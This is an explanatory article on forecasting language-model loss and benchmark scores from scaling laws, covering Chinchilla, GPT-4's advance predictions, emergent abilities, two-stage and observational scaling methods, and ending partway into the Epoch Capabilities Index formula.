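# Forecasting AI capabilities and benchmark scores from scaling laws

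## Scaling laws and the advance predictions for GPT-4

Scaling laws for language models are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Developers use them to plan training runs that cost too much to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate what a much larger model should achieve. Forecasters have since used the same curves to predict what future models will be able to do. The best-known early test came in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 along with forecasts of its performance it had made from far smaller models.

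A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to improve those probabilities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. For a transformer, the standard design, this is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to compute the probabilities, and about four more operations to compute the adjustments. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

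Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before developers teach the model to follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Pretraining reduces the loss directly and improves benchmark scores only as a by-product.

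### The two standard formulas

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other quantities are not the bottleneck. Some of these trends ran over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%.

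Their curves had no floor, and they knew this could not last. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect reader cannot tell which of several reasonable words a writer will pick. Kaplan and colleagues worked out that their own equations would start to contradict one another at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and at a loss near 1.7. A few months later Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put the floor into the formula:

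L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant a scales the part of the loss that more compute can reduce, b is negative and sets how fast that part shrinks, and c is the irreducible loss that more compute cannot remove. Henighan and colleagues could estimate c for images and video, but they could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even from the largest models of 2020.

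The second formula splits compute into its two ingredients. It comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters:

L(N,D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, a and b are new positive constants, and e is again the irreducible loss. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as model size and training data increase. The term a/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to capture all the patterns in text, and b/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The fit gave e = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.06 and the data penalty is 0.25, for a loss of 2.00. By this formula,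 GPT-3 was limited more by its training data than by its size.

The second formula reduces to the first when each compute budget C is split between N and D to minimize loss. Both penalties then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and with the fitted values the exponent is about −0.15.

The two teams disagreed sharply about how to split extra compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's group would make the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would increase each by a little over three times. Hoffmann's group tested this by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. Hoffmann's group traced part of the disagreement to the small size of most of Kaplan's 2020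 models and to their learning-rate schedules, which set how training steps shrink over a run and did not match the length of each run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to a difference in how the teams counted parameters, since Kaplan's group left out those that encode the vocabulary and Hoffmann's included them.

A scaling law can fit its own data well and still give misleading predictions for larger models. Hoffmann's group saw signs of this when fits to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs gave different projections. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzed the Hoffmann data and found that the formula fits the full dataset well, but that when it is fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

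### What the floor does to a forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how an extrapolation can go wrong. Compute is measured as a fraction of the planned large run, and the true curve has a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1.0. A forecaster who does not know the curve fits a pure power law, without c, to two small models, one trained with a millionth of the target compute and the other with a ten-thousandth.

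| Share of target compute | True loss | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/100,000 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 (the target) | 1.20 | 1.05 |

The pure power law predicts an improvement of 0.45 over the larger of the two small models, but the real improvement is 0.30. At less than four times the target compute, its prediction drops below 1.0, which is impossible.

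A third small model, shown in the middle row, would in principle reveal the mistake, but the two curves differ there by only 0.01. Kaplan's group estimated that changing the random seed of a run moves the loss by about 0.02. The right and wrong curves can therefore be nearly indistinguishable within the range of the small models, and the forecast depends on a constant that the data barely constrain. More runs help, as do runs closer to the target and a training recipe that behaves the same way at every size.

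A prediction's accuracy is better judged against the loss that could still be removed than against the total loss. In the example, missing the target's loss by 0.02 is an error of under 2% of the total, but 10% of the 0.2 that was still removable.

### OpenAI's forecasts

GPT-4's training run was too large for trial and error, so OpenAI needed training methods that behaved predictably from small scale to large. The launch page, *GPT-4*, describes the model as the company's first large one whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time.

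OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss. OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the loss floor, to models trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from that run. Loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. This was a sensible choice because outsiders could not have copied the code onto the web pages used for training, but it limited the forecast to one kind of text. In the plot, GPT-4's final loss appears to lie on the fitted curve. The report claims "high accuracy" but gives no numerical error and no values for a, b and c. Kaplan's group had found that loss on unfamiliar text falls in parallel with loss on the training distribution, with a roughly constant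 gap between them, so the success on code is decent evidence about loss in general.

The second forecast went beyond loss, to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. A model makes many attempts at each problem, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and the relation

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^−k

where E stands for the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants fitted for the purpose. The left side is zero when every attempt succeeds and grows as attempts fail. If a model solves each problem half the time it is 0.69, and at nine times in ten it is about 0.11.

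This measure cannot be used on problems that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Even a pass rate of one in ten thousand takes a very large number of attempts to estimate. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, and excluded the 15 hardest. This restriction is statistically reasonable, but it removes the cases where a forecast would be most valuable, which are abilities that are near zero in small models and appear only in large ones. OpenAI conjectured that the relation also holds for the hardest problems, but did not test this.

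OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. The report plots the prediction for the third easiest group, which has 23 problems, and it was very accurate. The predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible explanation is that the formula assumes the failure rate falls toward zero, while in practice a small share of failures may persist, which would show up first on the easiest problems.

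The prediction did not give GPT-4's HumanEval score of 67.0%, because that score is an ordinary average over all problems, which can't be calculated from an average of logarithms. For example, two problems with pass rates of 50% each have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 25% and 100%, but their ordinary averages are 50% and 62.5%.

OpenAI also published a case where extrapolation would have failed. The task, Hindsight Neglect, was a winning entry in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes it. The model reads about bets and must judge whether taking each one was the right decision. In the ten worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the question that follows, a bad bet wins: David had a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, played, and won.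 The correct answer is that he should not have played. Small models guess at random. Larger ones wrongly infer from the examples that any bet that wins was the right decision, and from about 10^22 FLOP they score below chance, yet GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

Fitting a line to the earlier models' results would have given the wrong direction for GPT-4. Such reversals are fairly common. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already found them on six of the contest's eleven tasks when it tested large enough models. Scale may not fully explain GPT-4's reversal, because McKenzie and colleagues could not establish whether the version OpenAI tested had also been further trained on human feedback.

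OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, and the horizontal axis of its plots shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. This matters little for the narrow question of whether the curve extrapolated, because changing the unit of compute changes the constant a but not the shape of the curve. The loss result is therefore good evidence that one developer, holding its recipe fixed, could extrapolate across a factor of 10,000 in compute.

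OpenAI's secrecy prevents outsiders from refitting the curve, checking how sensitive the forecast was to the estimate of c, or applying the result to another company's model. OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish and released them together with the outcomes, so outsiders cannot know whether other forecasts failed.

### An outsider's forecast

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, *GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempted the same kind of forecast using only public information. It predicted GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects on which random guessing scores 25%. The follow-up post, *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, gives the forecast as 79.4%, though the table in the original post has 78.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

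The forecaster first guessed the training compute from the number of chips OpenAI might own and the months it might run them, and arrived at 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Hoffmann's recommendations, that compute implied a model of about 175 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, for which the Hoffmann formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 1.87. Finally, the forecaster drew a straight line from loss to MMLU score through five older models, ranging from GPT-J (27.3%) to Google's PaLM (69.3%).

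Each step rests on an assumption: that a formula fitted to DeepMind's models also holds for OpenAI's, that benchmark scores rise linearly as loss falls, and that GPT-4 contains no important improvement in method. The assumption of linearity is the weakest. The line is extremely steep, rising about two percentage points for every 0.01 drop in loss. It reaches a perfect score at a loss of about 1.77, well above the formula's floor of 1.69, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way to the floor. The older models don't fit the line closely either. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, 2.00 and 1.99, but their scores are 43.9% and 60.0%.

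The forecaster called the result fairly accurate because the predicted score of 79.4% was within 8.1% of GPT-4's actual score of 86.4%. A commenter objected that forecasts near the top of a scale should be judged by error rates. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 1.5 times the actual 13.6%. The commenter's argument is stronger. Still, the forecast missed by 7 points, while assuming no progress beyond PaLM would have missed by 17.

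The follow-up attributes the shortfall partly to improvements in method that the forecast ignored, but the guess at compute may matter more. The research group Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the forecaster's figure. If that compute went to, say, 400 billion parameters and 9.2 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a loss of 1.83, and the same line converts that loss to an MMLU score of about 87%, which is almost exactly right. The close match is probably partly luck, because the line fits poorly even for the models it came from. But it does suggest that the largest error was in the compute estimate, an input that OpenAI knew and the outside forecaster had to guess.

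## From loss to benchmark accuracy

Loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, but the same models' benchmark scores can stay flat over a long stretch and then climb steeply. This can happen simply because probabilities multiply. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the benchmark gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gives each correct token a probability p produces the whole answer with probability p^10.

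| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.34 and adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 0.25 but adds 32 points. A forecaster who had tested only the two weakest models would have seen scores near zero, despite the improvement in per-token accuracy.

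### Emergent abilities

An ability is called emergent if small models perform near chance on it and performance rises sharply past some scale. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues made the idea prominent. If such jumps are common, tests on small models are of little use for predicting what a larger one will be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the jumps come from the scoring rule. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, restate the core of the argument as a formula for the error on an answer of ℓ tokens:

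error ≈ 1 − PP^(−ℓ)

PP is the perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss. Setting ℓ = 10 reproduces the table above. Schaeffer's group proposed smoother measures instead, such as ones that give partial credit.

Some jumps remain even when the metric is changed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) accept that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but point to work by Zhao and colleagues on abilities that remain "stubbornly emergent". In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) also allow for both cases, and cite a 2024 paper by Du and colleagues that links some real jumps to thresholds in the loss.

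For a forecaster, the dispute is about whether anything measurable improves while the score stays flat. If the probability of the correct answer rises steadily, one can extrapolate it and then convert it into a score. If the ability itself changes abruptly, there is no trend in small models to extrapolate. Improvement on a smoother metric also doesn't guarantee that the output is useful, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

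### The two-stage method

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's two-stage forecast for its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers first trained small models on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and found the best model size for each budget. They measured the task loss of those best models, which is the loss on a benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. They then fitted a line relating compute to task loss and extended it to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP planned for the large model.

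The second stage converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the task loss, b is the score from guessing and a + b is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which the curve is halfway between the two. The constant k sets the steepness, and it is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

Meta published the result for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, at 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the first fit. The second stage was easier, though, because Meta fitted the sigmoid to its older Llama 2 models as well as the small models. The largest Llama 2 model had used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the fit included points from much stronger models. A developer without an earlier generation of models would have to extrapolate the sigmoid too.

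*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on eight benchmarks without that help. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The ladder had 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of data. Training the ladder took under 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined.

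For the first stage, they applied the Hoffmann formula to task loss, with separate terms for model size and data. Many recent models are smaller and trained on far more data than is optimal for their training compute, because smaller models take less compute to run. A formula based on compute alone would predict the same loss for these models as for optimally trained ones that used the same compute. For the second stage, they fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 snapshots taken during the ladder's training runs. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to stabilize the fit on benchmarks where small models do poorly.

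The average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Both forecasts were within 2 points on four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU. When the team skipped the task loss and fitted accuracy directly to model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points.

These are good results for a ladder that used so little compute, but they depend on how the benchmark presents its questions. Bhagia's group used a format in which the model's answer is whichever option has the lowest loss. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and must name a letter. Models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, and the ladder had none that large. The researchers chose a smoother test, much as Schaeffer's argument would suggest, and this gave them a score they could forecast. The forecast is of little use for predicting scores on the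 lettered version.

The choice of loss also affects forecast accuracy. On ARC Challenge, the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model missed by 16.9% of the true score when it was based on task loss, and by 1.4% when it was based on loss on ordinary web text. On MMLU, task loss was the better choice. A forecaster has to choose before the true score is known, but fluctuations in task loss can serve as a warning sign. Benchmarks on which the largest ladder model's task loss fluctuated most near the end of training also tended to have the worst forecasts.

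### How often the trend is smooth

Averaging over many benchmarks makes forecasting easier. Gadre's group trained 104 models on three collections of text and fitted an exponential curve relating loss to the average error rate. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, their forecasts of the average error over 46 tasks were within 3% of the true value on all three collections. For HellaSwag alone, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the forecasts were off by 26% to 82%. Large errors on individual benchmarks can therefore cancel out in the average, so an accurate forecast of the average is of limited use to someone worried about one particular ability.

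Lourie and his coauthors went back to those 46 tasks one at a time. Only 18 of them, or 39%, showed the smooth and predictable improvement that a simple scaling law assumes. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for example rising and then falling.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with so much scatter that the curve is hard to fit.
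- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score is flat and then rises steeply, as with an emergent ability.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Models trained on different data have to be compared by their loss on the same validation text. They compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. The benchmark was CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on text in 100 programming languages.

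Only the horizontal axis had changed, not the scores. A likely explanation is that models trained on C4 have seen little code, so a C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code is probably better at English. A loss-to-accuracy curve is therefore specific to a combination of training data, validation text and task. This weakens any forecast that puts models from several developers on one line, such as the outsider's GPT-4 prediction.

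Smaller differences in set-up can matter too. On CommonsenseQA, Gadre's models gave a nonmonotonic trend, while models from another project gave a clean one. The two projects differed in several details, including the number of answer choices.

The 39% figure is not an estimate of the share of all benchmarks that can be forecast. Most of the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and may have been too weak to show a trend on many of the tasks. In one project, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range. The breakthrough type counts as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, which is less of a problem once some models are past the bend.

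### Predicting accuracy directly

The Apple team drew a more optimistic conclusion by dropping the loss altogether. Their law relates accuracy to compute in one step:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The formula resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's HumanEval results, but this one gives the overall score itself.

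This law can produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose α is about 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves −log Q. If Q starts at 5%, it rises to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The gains are largest in the middle and shrink toward the top.

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test on which the large models already score above 90%, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

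In a separate comparison on data from Krajewski's group, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The group attributes the larger errors to compounding, in which a small error in the first stage grows in the second. In the ten-token example, with a per-token probability of 0.9, overestimating the loss by 0.02, roughly the variation between random seeds, lowers the forecast from 35% to 29%.

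One-step forecasts by Bhagia's group failed badly, which seems to contradict this result, but the two tests differed a great deal. Krajewski's main fits kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 20, while Bhagia's targets had several hundred tokens per parameter. Bhagia's targets also used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model, compared with 6.7 times in Krajewski's test. Predicting loss as an intermediate step probably helps when the extrapolation is long and the small models' scores are barely above chance, and adds needless error when the scores already show a clear trend.

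Similar differences explain how Krajewski's group and Lourie's can both be right. Lourie's group counted how many tasks in a broad, unfiltered set showed a clean trend. Krajewski's group kept the training recipe fixed, chose twelve popular benchmarks, and excluded from each fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They report that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. When they switched the training data from a mixture that included code and maths to C4 alone, scores on code and maths fell to chance, while eight other tests kept clean trends.

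The evidence supports short forecasts within one training recipe once a score has clearly risen above the benchmark's floor. Developers can't use it to predict when a score will start to rise, which may be the most important question for a dangerous ability.

### Hints for models that score near zero

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address that problem by making the benchmark easier in small steps. One method, truncation, shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden. Logit mixing adds a stronger model's next-token preferences to those of the model under test. In each method, a number H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark.

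The three methods reveal small differences between weak models. The team used Delphi, an open series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. When half the words of the solution are visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scores above 7%, and larger models generally do better.

More help acts much like more compute, so one formula can cover both:

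score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

The function σ is a sigmoid running from 0 to 1, A is the ceiling, and B and F allow for a flat stretch at the bottom. The ratio β₂/β₁ gives the number of tenfold increases in compute equivalent to one unit of help. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

They used logit mixing and runs of at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. The stronger model in the mix was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was given the full solution.

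An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included runs up to 10^22 FLOP. But it was too high when fitted to only the three smallest models. Scores near zero barely constrain the curve, so it can err in either direction. In the worst case, a fit to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that a larger one would score close to 100% on AIME, an American school maths contest. The larger model scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

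The two-stage method did no better than the ordinary curve on the Delphi ladder. When it was fitted only to the small models, it predicted scores of almost zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because its second stage was also fitted only to near-zero scores. Adding stronger outside models fixed the sigmoid, as adding Llama 2 had for Meta, but small errors in the predicted loss still produced large errors in the score.

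Hinting reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and four families of finished models, on GSM8K, AIME and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The hinting forecasts averaged the results of truncation and masking. The main comparison covered only cases in which some models scored zero and others did not. A better method is most needed in those cases, but including only them makes the ordinary curve look worse than it would on an easier mix.

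Hints help forecasting only if they bring out differences in ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately useless hint that gives the correct answer with probability H. The score is then H + (1 − H) × the original score, so all models that originally scored zero have identical curves. They prove that no forecast from such hints can beat the best forecast from the original scores.

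The method needs a correct worked solution for every problem, which will be hard to get for problems near the limit of what anyone can solve. It is also sensitive to noise. Over nine fits to the Delphi ladder, the average error was 3.3 points with several random seeds for each smaller compute budget and 10.2 points with only one.

In the debate over emergence, the results favour the view that ability was building up before the score rose. At least on GSM8K, models that score equally poorly on the original test differ in orderly ways when given some help.

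### Learning the curve from other training runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, predict benchmark scores with a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a chosen formula. They trained it on the records of 144 open training runs. NeuNeu takes a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which use a sigmoid to map loss to accuracy.

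The logistic laws were given the true future loss, but NeuNeu was given the run's own early scores, which are very useful for prediction. A stripped-down version that used only those scores, without any loss data, beat the logistic laws on nine of the ten benchmarks Hu and colleagues list individually. NeuNeu is more limited than a scaling ladder because it can only forecast a run that has already started. The logistic laws did worst on models from outside the family they were fitted to, where their error was about four times as large.

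## Predicting scores across model families

Outsiders rarely have the compute to train a scaling ladder, but they can use published scores for hundreds of open models. Those models differ greatly in how well they use compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, list BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, which each took between 3 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, BLOOM scores 31% and Qwen1.5-14B scores 69%. The Hoffmann formula predicts almost the same loss for both, 1.99 and 1.96, so their differences in model size and amount of training data explain little of the gap. Better training text and methods probably explain much more of it.

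David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) was an early attempt to fit one curve to public models from many families. Owen related benchmark scores to training compute, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a logistic (sigmoid) curve gave him the most accurate results. He used an adjusted measure of compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the least compute that could reach a model's loss under the Hoffmann formula. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this is about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Meta used.

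The adjustment corrects for models that are unusually small for their training data, but not for better data or methods. Pimpale and colleagues report that Owen could predict the aggregate score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. Gadre's group found the same pattern among models trained with a single recipe.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan's group replaced compute with a measure of capability calculated from benchmark scores. They called this an observational scaling law because it relies on models that other people have already trained.

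"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (Ruan et al., 2024) starts with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. Base models are models that have only been pretrained. The paper then applies principal component analysis, which summarizes many correlated columns of numbers in a few. This method finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

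The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to maths and code, and the third gives most weight to programming. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others, and three numbers describe its performance almost as well as all eight benchmark scores.

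Ruan and colleagues then found that, within a family, the first component rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the fit explains over 90% of the variation. Each family has its own line, so families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but their capabilities are on a common scale.

The last step links the components to a new task:

P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

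accuracy = σ(P)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three components, and σ is again the sigmoid. All families share the weights β and the constant α, which are fitted once for each task. The third component can therefore have more weight for a task that depends on programming than for one about everyday knowledge.

### Equivalent compute

P has no natural unit, so Ruan's group converted it into the compute that a reference family would need to reach the same level. Their reference was Llama 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference family follows

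P = log₁₀(C) − 23

on some task, where C is training compute in FLOP. A model from another family has P = 0.5, for a predicted accuracy of 62%. A reference model would need log₁₀(C) = 23.5, or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, to match it. If the other model was trained with only 10^23 FLOP, it is about three times as efficient as the reference family.

This ratio applies to only one task, because the weights in P differ between tasks. A family trained mostly on code can be efficient at programming but inefficient at answering questions about the world. The ratio also depends on what the compute figure includes. Microsoft's Phi models looked far more efficient than the rest, but they were trained partly on text generated by other models, and the figures leave out the compute used to generate it.

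### Tests on stronger models

For the main test, Ruan's group fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP). They then predicted how the other 30 would score on BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's group had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many of the 47 models already had near-perfect scores on two arithmetic tasks, so the researchers made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removing GSM8K from the inputs.

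The predictions were close to the stronger models' actual scores on all four tasks and were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. A steep S-curve can look like a sudden jump when only five models are spread over a wide range of compute, but dozens of models from different families fill in the middle of the curve. The method was less accurate on a task that required transcribing words into phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

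The second test used agent benchmarks, on which a model takes a series of actions, for example in a game or on a website. The researchers held out the top tenth of the models and predicted their scores from the weaker ones. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, and HumanEval scores had a large weight in them on both benchmarks. However, three predictions are little evidence, and when the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

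The most convincing test came after Ruan's group published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against future models. Unlike OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, these formulas were public before anyone knew the outcomes. By 1 September the group had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the largest of the 47 models in the main fit. The formulas predicted scores on the emergent tasks well. Forecasts for GSM8K were reasonable, though somewhat off when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

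The method can also work with few models. When Ruan and colleagues chose 12 of the 47 models to cover a wide range of abilities, they got nearly the same predictions as with the full set. Random selections did much worse, even with more models.

### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

To predict how Llama 3.1 405B would do on an emergent task, Ruan's group needed its scores on the standard benchmarks, so someone had to train and test the model first. That makes it unfair to compare benchmark scores with training compute as predictors, since a developer knows the planned compute before a run and the scores only afterwards. Observational laws work well for estimating a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones, but a forecast for an unbuilt model still has to start from its compute and its family's efficiency.

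In the invented example, suppose a developer plans a run of 10^24 FLOP. The predicted accuracy depends heavily on how efficient the new model will be:

| Efficiency compared with the reference family | P | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.0 | 73% |
| About three times | 1.5 | 82% |
| Ten times | 2.0 | 88% |

Pimpale and colleagues point out that using an existing family's line would underestimate future models' performance, because newer families tend to be more efficient. A forecaster could estimate the new family's line from its smaller members, but that requires something close to a scaling ladder. Ruan's group typically needed at least five models to extrapolate from compute within a single family. Even then, the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

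In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) treat a family's efficiency as an unknown quantity drawn from a bell curve. In their model, extra parameters and training tokens have the same effect in every family, and only the starting level differs. The spread of the bell curve measures how uncertain a forecast is for a model nobody has evaluated. They argue that Ruan's group uses too many separate coefficients, which leads to poor fits and weak predictions. This criticism matters most for forecasts from compute, where each family needs its own line, because predictions from benchmark scores use one set of weights for all families.

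NeuNeu, the network built by Hu and colleagues, also works on model families outside its training data, but only once a run is under way. Each of these approaches reduces the information needed about a new family but still requires some.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan's group could use principal component analysis because less than 1% of the scores in their table were missing. A table covering a longer period can't be that complete, because few people test new models on benchmarks that every model now passes, or old models on benchmarks they would certainly fail.

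Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for such patchy data, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the possible table. Their formula gives each model one number and each benchmark two:

score = σ(s × (θ − d))

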